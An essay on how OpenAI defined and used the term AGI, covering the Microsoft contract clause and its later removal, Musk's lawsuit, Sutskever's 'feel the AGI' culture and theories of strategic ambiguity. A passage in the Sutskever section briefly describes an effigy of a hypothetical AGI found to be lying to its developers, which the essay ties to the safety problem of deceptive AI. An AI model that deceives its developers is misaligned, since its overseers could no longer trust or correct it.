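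Excluding AGI was supposed to protect the mission. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology. OpenAI also capped its first investors' profits at 100 times what they put in. GeekWire found an email among court documents in which Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies, and that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make its real money from Azure, its cloud computing business.

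If OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft would have no right to the new system. Until then, Microsoft could keep selling what OpenAI licensed to it. Few people seem to have worried about this condition in 2019, when AGI looked remote.

### The board's power to decide

In November 2023 VentureBeat reported that the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit parent would decide when OpenAI had "attained AGI", and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover an AGI system. The directors were to use the definition in OpenAI's Charter and settle the questions it left open themselves.

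Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was unusual for a board to decide such a specific operational question, though he saw no legal obstacle. He was more concerned that Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict with the non-profit's mission. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises start-ups, explained that the board could in principle take a valuable technology away from an investor because the directors owed their duty to the mission and most of them held no shares in OpenAI.

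That same month, the board fired Altman. He returned four days later with a largely new board. Text messages reviewed by GeekWire show that Nadella and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, commented on the board candidates and objected to some. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it had influenced the choice of directors, who would decide whether it lost its rights.

### The profit test

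Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, and the agreement from that year reportedly defined AGI in terms of profit. The companies did not publish the agreement, so outsiders know about it mainly from The Information, a technology news site, which cited documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to a summary of that report quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in all.

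The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* summarises a later report from The Information with more details. The companies called this standard "Sufficient AGI". Microsoft's maximum was $92 billion at the time. OpenAI's board would still make the decision, but Microsoft had to approve the method.

The $100 billion was the most that OpenAI could owe these investors under their profit caps, and probably wasn't anyone's estimate of how intelligent an AGI would be. The figure is a poor definition of general intelligence, as Hendrycks and colleagues' iPhone example shows. But it makes sense as a point at which investors give up their special rights, because by then OpenAI would have a system that could earn enough to pay them everything they were promised.

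This test was less precise than it looks because it depended on a system's "ability" to earn the money. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* described the test as if a system had to generate the money, and noted that OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029. But under the terms in the later report, OpenAI's board could declare Sufficient AGI before the company made any profit, provided that a method Microsoft accepted showed that the system could earn enough. The board would therefore be making a business forecast, with assumptions about customers, prices and competitors.

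OpenAI stood to gain from declaring that it had reached AGI, because that would end Microsoft's exclusive rights, while Microsoft stood to gain if AGI had not been reached. But Microsoft's approval of the method for deciding made a surprise declaration difficult. One source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If so, Microsoft would have lost less from a declaration than people generally assumed. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concluded that OpenAI was more stuck with Microsoft than Microsoft was with OpenAI.

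### The 2025 dispute

The AGI clause became a serious problem when OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. Microsoft could block the change because its 2019 investment gave it the right to approve major decisions. Microsoft wanted OpenAI to give up the clause, and OpenAI refused.

According to OODA Loop's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach it. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. The definition also mattered to Microsoft because the contract reportedly barred it from building its own AGI until 2030.

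The negotiators discussed replacing "AGI" with "artificial superintelligence". This would have helped Microsoft by setting a higher threshold, but the new term had no agreed test either.

OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it did not complete the restructuring by the end of the year, according to The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. Microsoft could use its veto over the restructuring to bargain for better terms, and OpenAI could bargain by threatening to declare that it had achieved AGI. That threat was useful partly because the definition of AGI was vague. If both sides had agreed on a test that OpenAI's models clearly failed, Microsoft would have had little to fear from an early declaration.

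### The expert panel

The companies announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an "independent expert panel" would now have to verify the declaration. OpenAI (2025) listed what would follow from the panel's approval:

- OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.
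- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI.

A verified declaration of AGI would therefore no longer cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's best models, but it would still be expensive for Microsoft. OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, so the declaration would save OpenAI $2 billion for every $10 billion in revenue. Microsoft now owned about 27 percent of OpenAI and would recover part of the loss as a shareholder, but it would still be better off without the declaration.

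The panel gave Microsoft some protection against a premature declaration of AGI but no remedy for a late one. Under the published terms, the panel's job was to verify OpenAI's declaration, and OpenAI decided whether to make one, so the panel would have had nothing to verify if OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticised the companies for not publishing the panel's criteria or naming its members, and argued that the companies with the most at stake were making the decision themselves. The second claim is overstated if the panel was independent, but outsiders couldn't check that without knowing who chose the experts and what instructions they received.

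On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. The same day, Microsoft and OpenAI issued a joint statement that the terms of their own agreement still applied. They wrote that the "AGI definition and processes are unchanged", but did not repeat the definition.

Two months later, on 27 April, the companies changed the terms. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded that the clause was gone. In September, Brockman said that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, which supports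 their conclusion. The announcement also leaves out Microsoft's rights to research methods, so it is less clear what happened to those.

OpenAI has also changed its account of who decides when it has attained AGI. In 2023 its website described this as the board's power. The current version of OpenAI's *Our structure* does not mention that power.

### One model under three tests

Whether a model counts as AGI could depend heavily on which version of the contract applies. Suppose OpenAI builds a model that outperforms most office workers and needs little supervision. Companies use it to do the work of 50 million employees, but rivals sell similar models, so competition limits OpenAI's profit to $60 a year per employee, or $3 billion a year in total.

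Under the Charter's definition, OpenAI's directors would have to decide whether office work amounts to "most economically valuable work". As in the earlier example of a 100-worker economy, they could say yes by counting wages or no by counting jobs. A yes would benefit OpenAI, and the definition would let the directors choose to count wages.

The profit test was about the ability to earn $100 billion, so the result depends on whether the method assumes competition and how many years of profit it counts. At $3 billion a year, the model would take more than 33 years to earn that much, and seems to fail. Without competitors, OpenAI might be able to use the same model to make $1,000 a year for each employee, or $50 billion in total, and would reach $100 billion in two years. Microsoft could refuse to approve a method with assumptions that favoured OpenAI.

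The panel would consider the model only if OpenAI declared it to be AGI. If the contract still used the 2019 definition, the experts would face the same choice between jobs and wages as the directors. They might have less to gain from either answer, but two equally honest panels could still reach opposite verdicts, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would stop under only one of them.

### Amazon's investment

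Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a partnership that OpenAI announced in February 2026. According to press reports, part of the money depended on OpenAI reaching AGI, though this condition is much less well documented than the Microsoft clause.

If the reports are right, OpenAI would again gain from being judged to have reached AGI, this time by receiving investment from Amazon rather than keeping money it would otherwise have paid. Amazon would presumably want proof before it paid. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* argued that the secrecy of the Microsoft agreement and the sums involved made a contractual dispute almost inevitable. A condition that decided whether Amazon paid billions of dollars would carry a similar risk unless the companies had agreed on a clearer test.

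### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it much of its early funding, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in February 2024. In *Complaint*, Musk (2024) asked a California court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence. He wanted the same ruling for Q*, a model he believed OpenAI was developing.

His evidence that GPT-4 was AGI was mostly exam results. It had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th on the verbal section of the GRE, the graduate school admission test, and had got 77 percent on an advanced sommelier exam. He also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

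This was a weak case under the licence's definition. A model can pass the bar exam without being able to run a lawyer's cases, and the word "incomplete" weakens the claim that AGI has already arrived. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 only 27 percent on their test. GPT-4 better fits the looser definition in Musk's complaint, which describes AGI as a machine with "intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human". A judge would have had to choose between the two definitions before considering the exam results.

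The judge would also have had to make a decision that, as Musk acknowledged, the licence left to OpenAI's board. Musk argued that the directors appointed after Altman's return lacked expertise in AI and could not decide independently.

Musk dropped this lawsuit in June 2024 and later sued again in federal court. The case that went to trial in 2026 was mainly about whether OpenAI had betrayed its origins as a non-profit. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Trial Against OpenAI Hits Some Rough Spots in First Week* (2026) reports that Musk accused Altman and Brockman of subverting OpenAI's mission by taking billions from Microsoft and turning it into a for-profit company. He wanted between $79 billion and $134 billion in damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026). But Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI*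 (2026) reports that he acknowledged on the witness stand that no contract set the terms of his donations.

According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), the jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, whose lawyers argued that Musk had sued too late. Jurors could reach a verdict on that ground without deciding whether GPT-4 was AGI. The jury was advisory under the plan described in MLex's *Musk, OpenAI, Microsoft agree to bifurcate looming US trial on for-profit conversion* (2026), so the final decision belonged to the judge. Musk said he would appeal.

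By then a ruling on GPT-4 would probably have had little effect on Microsoft's future rights. The trial was due to begin on 27 April, the day Microsoft and OpenAI announced that OpenAI's payments would no longer depend on its technology.

### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI's Charter promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI and to assist it instead. Applying this promise also requires a judgment about AGI. It is even harder to apply than the AGI clause, because its typical trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, requires a forecast. Two OpenAI directors could agree about everything a rival's models can do now and are likely to do in two years, yet disagree about whether the trigger has been met. One might think that AGI means outperforming people at most office work and give the rival a 70 percent chance. The other might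 think that AGI must also learn new jobs as well as a person can, and give it 10 percent. Only the first would conclude that OpenAI should prepare to stop competing. They would also have to agree on whether the rival was safety-conscious, which has no agreed test either.

OpenAI's incentives here are the opposite of those in its agreements with Microsoft. Declaring that it had achieved AGI could have brought it money and freedom, but deciding that a rival was close to AGI would require it to give up its business, or at least change it completely. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft, and it is hard to see how it could pay for them if it stopped competing. A loose definition would let OpenAI use a low standard for its own models and a high one for a rival's, though there is no evidence that it has done so.

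The promise also seems to assume that one project will be clearly ahead. If Astra is AGI, as Brockman believes, rivals with similar models were probably close to AGI too. The Charter doesn't specify what should happen when several companies are close at once, and there is no public sign that OpenAI has applied the promise to any of them. Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake and enough power to demand an outside panel, but nobody has comparable power to enforce the Charter.

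### Money, dates and caps

In their April 2026 agreement, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the question of whether AGI had arrived with terms that an accountant could check. The payments are 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue and stop after 2030 or when they reach a cap, and the licence lasts through 2032. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* notes that the companies have not disclosed the cap, though they presumably know it. They may still disagree about what counts as revenue, but courts and auditors have long dealt with such disputes.

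OpenAI made a similar change to its own structure. It no longer caps investors' profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns ordinary shares, as the other investors do, and will receive significantly more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

These terms are much easier to apply, but they don't serve the original clause's purpose. In 2019, OpenAI asked Microsoft to leave AGI "for the Nonprofit and the rest of humanity", so that a single profit-driven company would not control a technology that could change the world. A date can't prevent that, because it arrives whether or not anyone has built AGI. If OpenAI builds a system in 2029 that everyone accepts as AGI, Microsoft will have a licence to it through 2032, on the same terms as for any other OpenAI model.

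## What was "feel the AGI", and what did it do inside OpenAI?

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and was its chief scientist. While OpenAI and Microsoft were writing AGI into their contracts, he constantly told colleagues to "feel the AGI," and he led employees in chanting the phrase at one of the company's holiday parties. He left in May 2024.

Outsiders learned of the chant in November 2023, just after the board fired Altman, from an article in The Atlantic by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel. Willison, in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, notes that the article drew on Hao's research for a book, which was published in May 2025 as *Empire of AI*. Big Think reports that Hao interviewed more than 260 people who worked for OpenAI or were close to it. An article adapted from the book drew on more than 90 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*,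 which quotes it at length. These numbers include everyone Hao spoke to on any subject, and her most famous scenes are based on far fewer people.

### How well the stories are sourced

The chant is probably the most reliable of these stories, because Sutskever led it in front of colleagues who could have contradicted the account. *Altman@Microsoft, Shear@OpenAI, Chaos@Everywhere*, a video made on the Monday after Altman's firing, adds that Sutskever asked "do you feel the AGI" in job interviews. This detail seems to come from a single researcher, Adam Roberts, who ended up at Google DeepMind.

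Sutskever also had a local artist make a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI, one that works against human interests, and burned it at a retreat for OpenAI's leaders. Business Insider's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever once burned a wooden effigy* (2023) reports that The Atlantic heard this from two people "familiar with the event", who may not have seen it themselves. Business Insider places the retreat in 2023, but Hao's book dates it to September 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The book says he burned an effigy again at a later retreat, which might explain the discrepancy.

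According to the book, the effigy specifically represented an AGI that OpenAI had built and thought was good, until the company discovered that it was lying. Sutskever said OpenAI's duty was to destroy it.

In the summer of 2023, Sutskever was describing his plans to a group of new researchers when he began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker". One of them interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," he replied, adding that going into it would be optional. He explained that governments everywhere would want such a powerful technology, so the scientists behind it would need protection.

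Only the researcher who interrupted describes this exchange firsthand. Two other sources told Hao that Sutskever commonly mentioned such a bunker, but she doesn't say that they were at the meeting. Later articles overstated this evidence. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, attribute his words to "people present at the time". Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI’s Top Scientist Wanted to “Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI”*, says that two other people were present. Neither OpenAI nor Sutskever responded when Hetzner and Ivanova asked for comment.

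### A feeling in place of a test

A job candidate asked "Do you feel the AGI?" has to state a conviction. Suppose one candidate thinks AGI means a machine that can do most paid work, and expects it within five years. Another thinks chatbots are already AGI. Both can answer yes, and the interviewer may never learn that they disagree. A third candidate, who knows the research just as well but expects progress to level off, would have to say no or pretend. The interviewer can tell from the answers who shares Sutskever's excitement, but the answers aren't evidence of who is right.

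Jan Leike used the phrase as an instruction. He and Sutskever had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI much smarter than people. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he publicly criticised the company's priorities and ended with a message to its employees: "Learn to feel the AGI." Fortune (2024) also quotes his next sentence, in which he told them to act with "the gravitas appropriate" to their work. Leike apparently meant that people who really expected AGI would be more careful, whereas Sutskever had chanted the same words to express enthusiasm.

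Fast Company Middle East reports that Altman answered Leike with "He's right" and said OpenAI had a lot more to do. Altman was responding to the criticism as a whole, so he may not have had the slogan in mind. But he could easily have agreed with the slogan, since employees who felt the AGI equally strongly could still disagree about whether OpenAI should slow down or ship the next product sooner.

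Outsiders mostly used the phrase as a joke. Futurism put "Feel The AGI" above Al-Sibai's story about the bunker. Wegner, a newsletter writer sceptical of the industry, brought up the chants when Sutskever began to sound less sure that bigger models would be enough.

OpenAI's employees continued to hint at what they felt, and in January 2025 their online teasers set off rumours that the company had secretly achieved AGI. Altman wrote that "Twitter hype is out of control again" and told fans to cut their expectations by a factor of 100, according to Fortune (2025). He also said that OpenAI had not built AGI, but he didn't say what would have counted, so readers had to take his word for it. In September 2026, Brockman also used the word "feel" when he told reporters about the AGI era.

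### Ritual, morale or a researcher's hunch

Hao interprets it largely in religious terms. She and Warzel compared Sutskever to a spiritual leader, and she said in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* that the quest for AGI is "a faith-based idea". Some of her sources used similar language. The researcher who asked about the bunker told her that Sutskever and others believed AGI would "bring about a rapture", and added, "Literally, a rapture." Hao also told TechCrunch that some people's voices shook with the fervour of their belief.

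There are reasons to be cautious about a religious interpretation. "Rapture" was a colleague's description of what Sutskever believed, and his stated reason for wanting a bunker was that governments might come after his scientists, a worldly concern. The effigy in Hao's book illustrates a technical problem that safety researchers study, an AI that appears to share its developers' goals but is deceiving them, although burning it does look like a ritual. Hao is also a critic of OpenAI who compares it to a colonial empire with a civilising mission, so a religious interpretation suits her argument.

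Hao told Big Think that she had at first assumed talk of AI saving or destroying the world was just rhetoric that helped companies gain power. She changed her mind after meeting people who trembled as they described AI killing everyone they loved. Her interviews are therefore good evidence that some people in AI believe what they say. She still finds it hard to tell whether Altman shares their beliefs or just finds them useful.

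A more mundane explanation is that "feel the AGI" was a company slogan, and people chanted it at a party for fun. Many start-ups promise to change the world, and Hao agrees that OpenAI's sense of mission differed from theirs mainly in degree. The sense of mission had practical uses from the beginning. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, says early recruits took large pay cuts and heard the pitch "You're going to save the world". When Meta was hiring away OpenAI's staff in the summer of 2025, Gizmodo described OpenAI as "preaching mission over money".

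OpenAI's employees also joked about themselves. Al-Sibai reports that they nicknamed Altman's brief removal "The Blip". Sutskever may also have been joking when he said the bunker would be optional. Two more people had heard him mention a bunker, so he brought it up often, but he could have been repeating a joke.

Outside parties and retreats, Sutskever acted in ways that irony doesn't explain. By mid-2023, after a career spent mostly on making AI more capable, he was devoting half his time to AI safety. In May 2026 he testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had spent a year gathering evidence of Altman's alleged dishonesty for a 52-page document. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports his view that Altman's behavior was "not conducive to any grand goal", such as building AGI safely. Sutskever may have had other grievances, and he was describing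 his motives years later in court, but he seems to have treated AGI as a practical goal that a bad chief executive could ruin.

The phrase may also have referred to something that researchers had observed but found hard to put into words. Language models make fewer errors in predicting text as developers give them more computing power and data, and the errors fall along a fairly smooth curve known as a scaling law. If each tenfold increase in computing power cut a model's errors by 10 percent, three such increases would leave about 73 percent of the original errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The curve predicts that figure but not whether the model will be able to write a legal brief or run a business, so a researcher has to rely on judgment to get from the curve to a belief in AGI.

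Sutskever had good reason to trust his judgment. In 2012 he was one of the three creators of AlexNet, an image-recognition system that persuaded much of the field to take large neural networks seriously. When Sutskever left OpenAI, Brockman recalled that the two of them had acted on their conviction that deep learning, the training of such networks, could lead to AGI when other people saw no sign of it. Other companies could have made the same bet. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern points out in *Is OpenAI OK?* that researchers at the Chinese company Baidu published the first modern paper on scaling laws, but OpenAI was the company that bet heavily on them.

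Sutskever also revised his view when he saw new evidence. According to *Ilya Sutskever’s New Playbook for AGI*, a newsletter summary from The AI Corner, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that bigger models would keep improving but that the next breakthroughs would need new methods of learning. He was struck by how models that excel on benchmarks still fail at simple tasks. He was still amazed, though, and opened the conversation by saying how crazy it was "that all of this is real".

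This explanation fits Sutskever better than the other two do, but it can't account for everyone who joined in. Some employees at the party had presumably never trained a large model. When they chanted "feel the AGI", they were at least partly relying on his confidence.

It is hard to know how much people at OpenAI influenced one another. Hao has followed some employees for years and says their beliefs changed dramatically after they joined. She blames an echo chamber in which clever, respected colleagues talk with religious undertones every day. But OpenAI's models also improved enormously in those years, and watching this might have made someone a believer without any social pressure.

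Comparing employees with experts elsewhere could help separate these explanations. Hao cites a survey in which about 75 percent of experienced AI researchers without industry ties doubted that the field was on a path to AGI. This supports her view only weakly, because the survey took place in 2025, before models such as Astra, and respondents may have had different ideas of AGI in mind.

### AGI in OpenAI's values and team names

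In autumn 2023 OpenAI made AGI an official company value. Its careers page had listed six values: audacious, thoughtful, unpretentious, impact-driven, collaborative and growth-oriented. Semafor noticed that the company had quietly replaced them with five new ones. The first was "AGI focus", and the others were "Intense and scrappy", "Scale", "Make something people love" and "Team spirit". According to Futurism, OpenAI told applicants that it was committed to "safe, beneficial AGI" and that "anything that doesn't help with that is out of scope".

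It is hard to find a project that this would exclude, although it sounds strict. A month later OpenAI announced the GPT Store, where users could make money from customised chatbots. A sceptical employee could have called the store a distraction from AGI. A supporter could have replied that it would raise money for research, or that AGI would develop out of products like these. To decide between them, OpenAI's managers would have needed a shared idea of what they were building and how to build it. Semafor's article quotes two definitions, the one in the Charter and Altman's comparison of AGI to "a median human that you could hire as a co-worker". A system as good as the median human would not outperform people at most work, so the chief executive's threshold was lower than the Charter's.

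The term "AGI" also appeared in job and team names. OpenAI had "AGI safety" researchers and an "AGI readiness" team, which considered whether the company and the world were prepared. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of its computing power to superalignment. That promise was much easier to check than a slogan, and Leike's departure in May 2024 raised doubts that OpenAI would keep it. The company dissolved the Superalignment team that month and the readiness team in October.

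Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) that the number of staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He suspected that many of those who left shared his belief that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI but not ready for the consequences. He had joined hoping the company would behave more responsibly as AGI approached, and he resigned when he lost confidence that it would. If he was right about his colleagues, feeling the AGI led some employees who took OpenAI's stated goal very seriously to leave.

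Dario Amodei had a similar experience before he left to co-found Anthropic. According to Tech Brew's summary of notes he made at the time, his top safety demand when OpenAI negotiated Microsoft's 2019 investment was the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a safer project that was closer to AGI. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger with such a project.

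OpenAI has kept AGI in its mission statement. US charities must describe their mission in their annual tax returns, and Willison (2026) notes that the tax authorities can use this description to judge whether an organisation still deserves its tax exemption. Fortune (2026) counts six changes to OpenAI's statement in nine returns. The most recent version no longer mentions safety but still mentions AGI.

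Altman's April 2026 principles barely mention AGI and are a bigger change from the 2023 values. Desmarais (2026) concluded that OpenAI had become more interested in getting its technology to more people, and Digital Today described a shift towards competitiveness and infrastructure.

### Gwern's question about OpenAI

Gwern's *Is OpenAI OK?*, written after Sutskever's departure in 2024, asks whether OpenAI had lost its "mojo", by which he mainly means its taste in research, though people sometimes cite the essay as an argument that the company had lost its sense of mission. In 2020 OpenAI had far less money and computing power than Google, but in Gwern's view it had a small group of people who recognised that scaling was about to work and were willing to bet on it.

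By 2024 most of them had left. Gwern thought those who remained had reason to fear speaking up, because OpenAI could take away departing employees' shares, which could be most of their wealth. He also argued that a company that drives out its safety researchers damages its own future products. For example, safety-minded researchers helped develop the technique of training models on human ratings of their answers, which made chatbots far more useful and led to ChatGPT.

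Gwern argued that the damage might not show for years. Once OpenAI had demonstrated that scaling worked, any rich company could keep scaling without much imagination. OpenAI could therefore release better models and report higher revenue while losing the ability to spot the next big idea. He acknowledged that this loss might not matter much if the rest of the path to AGI was mostly engineering and data.

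Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 two years later are evidence against the bleaker version of Gwern's story, in which OpenAI was already doomed. They don't completely refute it, because he expected a declining OpenAI to keep looking successful for a while, which makes his argument hard to test. A better test than the quality of its next model would be whether OpenAI or a rival comes up with the next idea as important as scaling.

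Gwern's essay also suggests that OpenAI's early employees succeeded because some of them were right about a specific technical question. So teaching new recruits to say that they feel the AGI won't give them good judgment about which experiments to run.

### Similar language at other companies

Gwern expected OpenAI's visionaries to join Anthropic, follow Sutskever or take a chance on Google. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded in 2024, most resembles OpenAI as it was when its staff chanted "feel the AGI". It took OpenAI's "AGI focus" further by naming itself after its goal, and The AI Corner describes it as a "single mission company" with one goal and one product.

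Sutskever has also become more specific about what he wants to build. According to the newsletter's summary, he expects the first such system to learn extremely fast and pick up one job after another once people start using it, rather than know everything from the start. This is close to the idea of adaptability that Goldfeder and colleagues prefer to AGI. His description still isn't an operational definition, because he hasn't said how fast the system would have to learn, but it excludes a model that stops learning when its training ends.

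Meta has used the goal mainly to recruit, but it also offered researchers lavish pay, so a researcher could join for the salary without caring about AGI. OpenAI's early recruits had accepted less money for the sake of the mission.

Anthropic is a useful comparison because several of its founders came from OpenAI and shared the belief in scaling. Its warnings to investors about human extinction are at least as dramatic as Sutskever's bunker. Amodei still believed something enormous was coming when he left OpenAI, but he has built one of its main rivals without adopting "AGI" as his own term for what was coming.

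## How can an undefined word hold a company together?

An AI company can do without the word "AGI", as Anthropic does. But OpenAI kept it, and thousands of people have worked there towards a goal they would describe in different ways. Scholars have explained similar cases of unity without agreement in museums, protest movements and religious ceremonies. They disagree about what unites people, and therefore about what would end that unity.

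### Agreeing in the abstract

In *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984), the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg disputed the common advice that managers should be as clear as possible. He argued that people in organisations pursue several, often conflicting goals at once, so a clear statement may please some colleagues only by alienating others. He used the term "strategic ambiguity" for vagueness that helps people deal with these conflicts.

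Eisenberg thought ambiguity could promote "unified diversity". A leader states a goal in abstract terms and listeners fill in the details with what they already want, so they can all support the same statement. Ambiguity also lets an organisation change direction without disowning its earlier statements. And it protects people already in a strong position, because staff who trust a leader tend to read a vague statement generously, and the leader can later reject any reading that becomes awkward.

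OpenAI's mission could serve all these purposes. For example, its promise that AGI will benefit humanity survived while OpenAI changed from a non-profit laboratory into a company that sells chatbots. OpenAI could have used the term's vagueness without anyone planning it, since Goertzel's circle had left AGI vague years before OpenAI existed.

The best evidence for Eisenberg's idea comes from other workplaces. Jean-Louis Denis and colleagues (2011) studied a hospital merger in which planners removed details from an agreement so that everyone would be comfortable signing it. *Shaping Strategic Action Through the Rhetorical Construction and Exploitation of Ambiguity*, by Sillince, Jarzabkowski and Shaw, describes a business school that was trying to become more international, where people used the strategy's vagueness both to protect their own interests and to invite others to take part. Similarly,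 a safety researcher at an AI company might cite the duty to make AGI benefit everyone to defend a slow project, while a product manager might cite the same duty to defend a fast one.

Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) note that other researchers treat ambiguity as a lasting problem, because people can't fix a plan if it is too vague for them to see what is wrong with it. Whether ambiguity helps or harms may depend on what the document is for. *The Burden of Ambiguity* (2018) describes a cooperative where vague job descriptions left key positions dysfunctional and led to a crisis. Its bylaws were also vague, but this let members reinterpret the organisation's goals and make the changes needed to become solvent. By analogy, a vague mission might do an AI company little harm, while a vague rule about who can stop a release could be disastrous.

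Junior staff may also benefit less from ambiguity than their managers do. Annette Markham's 1996 study of a small design company considered whether unequal power stops employees from speaking freely when managers are vague, according to *Topic*, a research summary from the Institute for PR. If an engineer and a chief executive have different ideas of AGI, the chief executive's is much more likely to affect the budget.

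### An invented company of 100 people

If Eisenberg is right, a company should lose support when its leaders become more specific. An AI company might have 100 employees who all say they are building AGI. Forty might mean a machine that can do most paid work, 35 might mean one that can learn and reason about as wide a range of things as a person can, and 25 might mean one that makes major scientific discoveries. As long as the company leaves AGI undefined, all 100 can support its mission.

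Now suppose the managers adopt an official definition, and one in five of the employees who disagree with it resign. All the numbers here are invented.

| Official definition | Employees who agree | Employees who disagree | Resignations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not tested | Not tested | 0 |
| Economic | 40 | 60 | 12 |
| Cognitive | 35 | 65 | 13 |
| Scientific discovery | 25 | 75 | 15 |

Choosing any one of the three definitions would disappoint a majority of employees. The managers could instead say that a system must meet all three standards to count as AGI. Everyone would accept such a system, so the company might lose nobody over this compromise as long as its models fail all three.

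The trouble starts when a model passes only one test. Suppose the company has promised to stop selling its models once it reaches AGI, then builds one that does most paid work better than people but can't learn a new job and hasn't discovered anything. Forty employees now think the company must stop selling, while 60 think it can continue, and the compromise turns out to have favoured the 60.

The dispute could return even sooner over money, because a research director has to divide the company's computers between office software, research on learning and a mathematics project. Whatever she chooses will favour somebody's idea of AGI, even if she never mentions a definition. When a goal is vague, the people who build a system can pursue their own version of it, and outsiders may assume that the system achieves something it doesn't. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this kind of opportunity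 "conceptual arbitrage".

### Cooperation without consensus

People who know they disagree can still work well together. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer (1989) concluded that "Consensus is not necessary for cooperation" after studying the history of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley from 1907 to 1939. Its founder, the amateur naturalist Annie Alexander, hired Joseph Grinnell as director. Grinnell wanted to learn how the environment affects evolution, but he depended on amateur collectors, university administrators and hired field hands, many of whom had other concerns.

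They attributed the museum's success partly to what they called boundary objects. These are things that several groups use in their own ways, but that stay similar enough for all the groups to recognise. One was California. The amateurs' maps of the state showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps were shaded to show ecological zones, but both had the same outline.

AGI resembles a boundary object because different groups can interpret it differently. But Star (2010) objected in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* that people had focused too much on this flexibility. A boundary object also has to meet the needs of people's work, and those people have to move back and forth between a loose shared version and their own more precise ones.

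A model such as GPT-4 fits this fuller description better than AGI does, because nobody can inspect AGI. Researchers, safety testers and salespeople could all use GPT-4 for their own purposes, and when one group found a fault, the others could see it too.

Grinnell also gave the museum's collectors precise procedures for preserving and describing an animal, which they could follow without caring about his theories. AI companies likewise have detailed procedures for training and testing models, and these may explain much of the cooperation that outsiders attribute to a shared goal. If so, OpenAI could drop the word "AGI" with little effect on its daily work.

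### One name for many demands

In *On Populist Reason*, the political theorist Ernesto Laclau (2005) describes how people who want different things come to feel that they are on the same side. Some may want higher wages and others better housing or the vote, but they can't get these from those in power. Because they face the same opponent, they begin to see their demands as related. One demand then comes to stand for all of them and loses some of its own meaning as it does so. Laclau called the name of such a demand an empty signifier. For example, the symbols of the Polish trade union Solidarity first represented the demands of a group of workers in Gdańsk, but came to represent a much wider opposition to the regime.

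"AGI" can stand for many hopes in the same way, including cures for diseases, an end to dull office work and new physics. But Laclau's theory also requires an opponent. OpenAI had opponents at first, because its founders worried that Google would dominate AI, and many researchers elsewhere considered AGI disreputable. Today OpenAI is one of the most powerful companies in the field. Its employees might see rival companies as opponents, but those companies mostly want to build the same thing.

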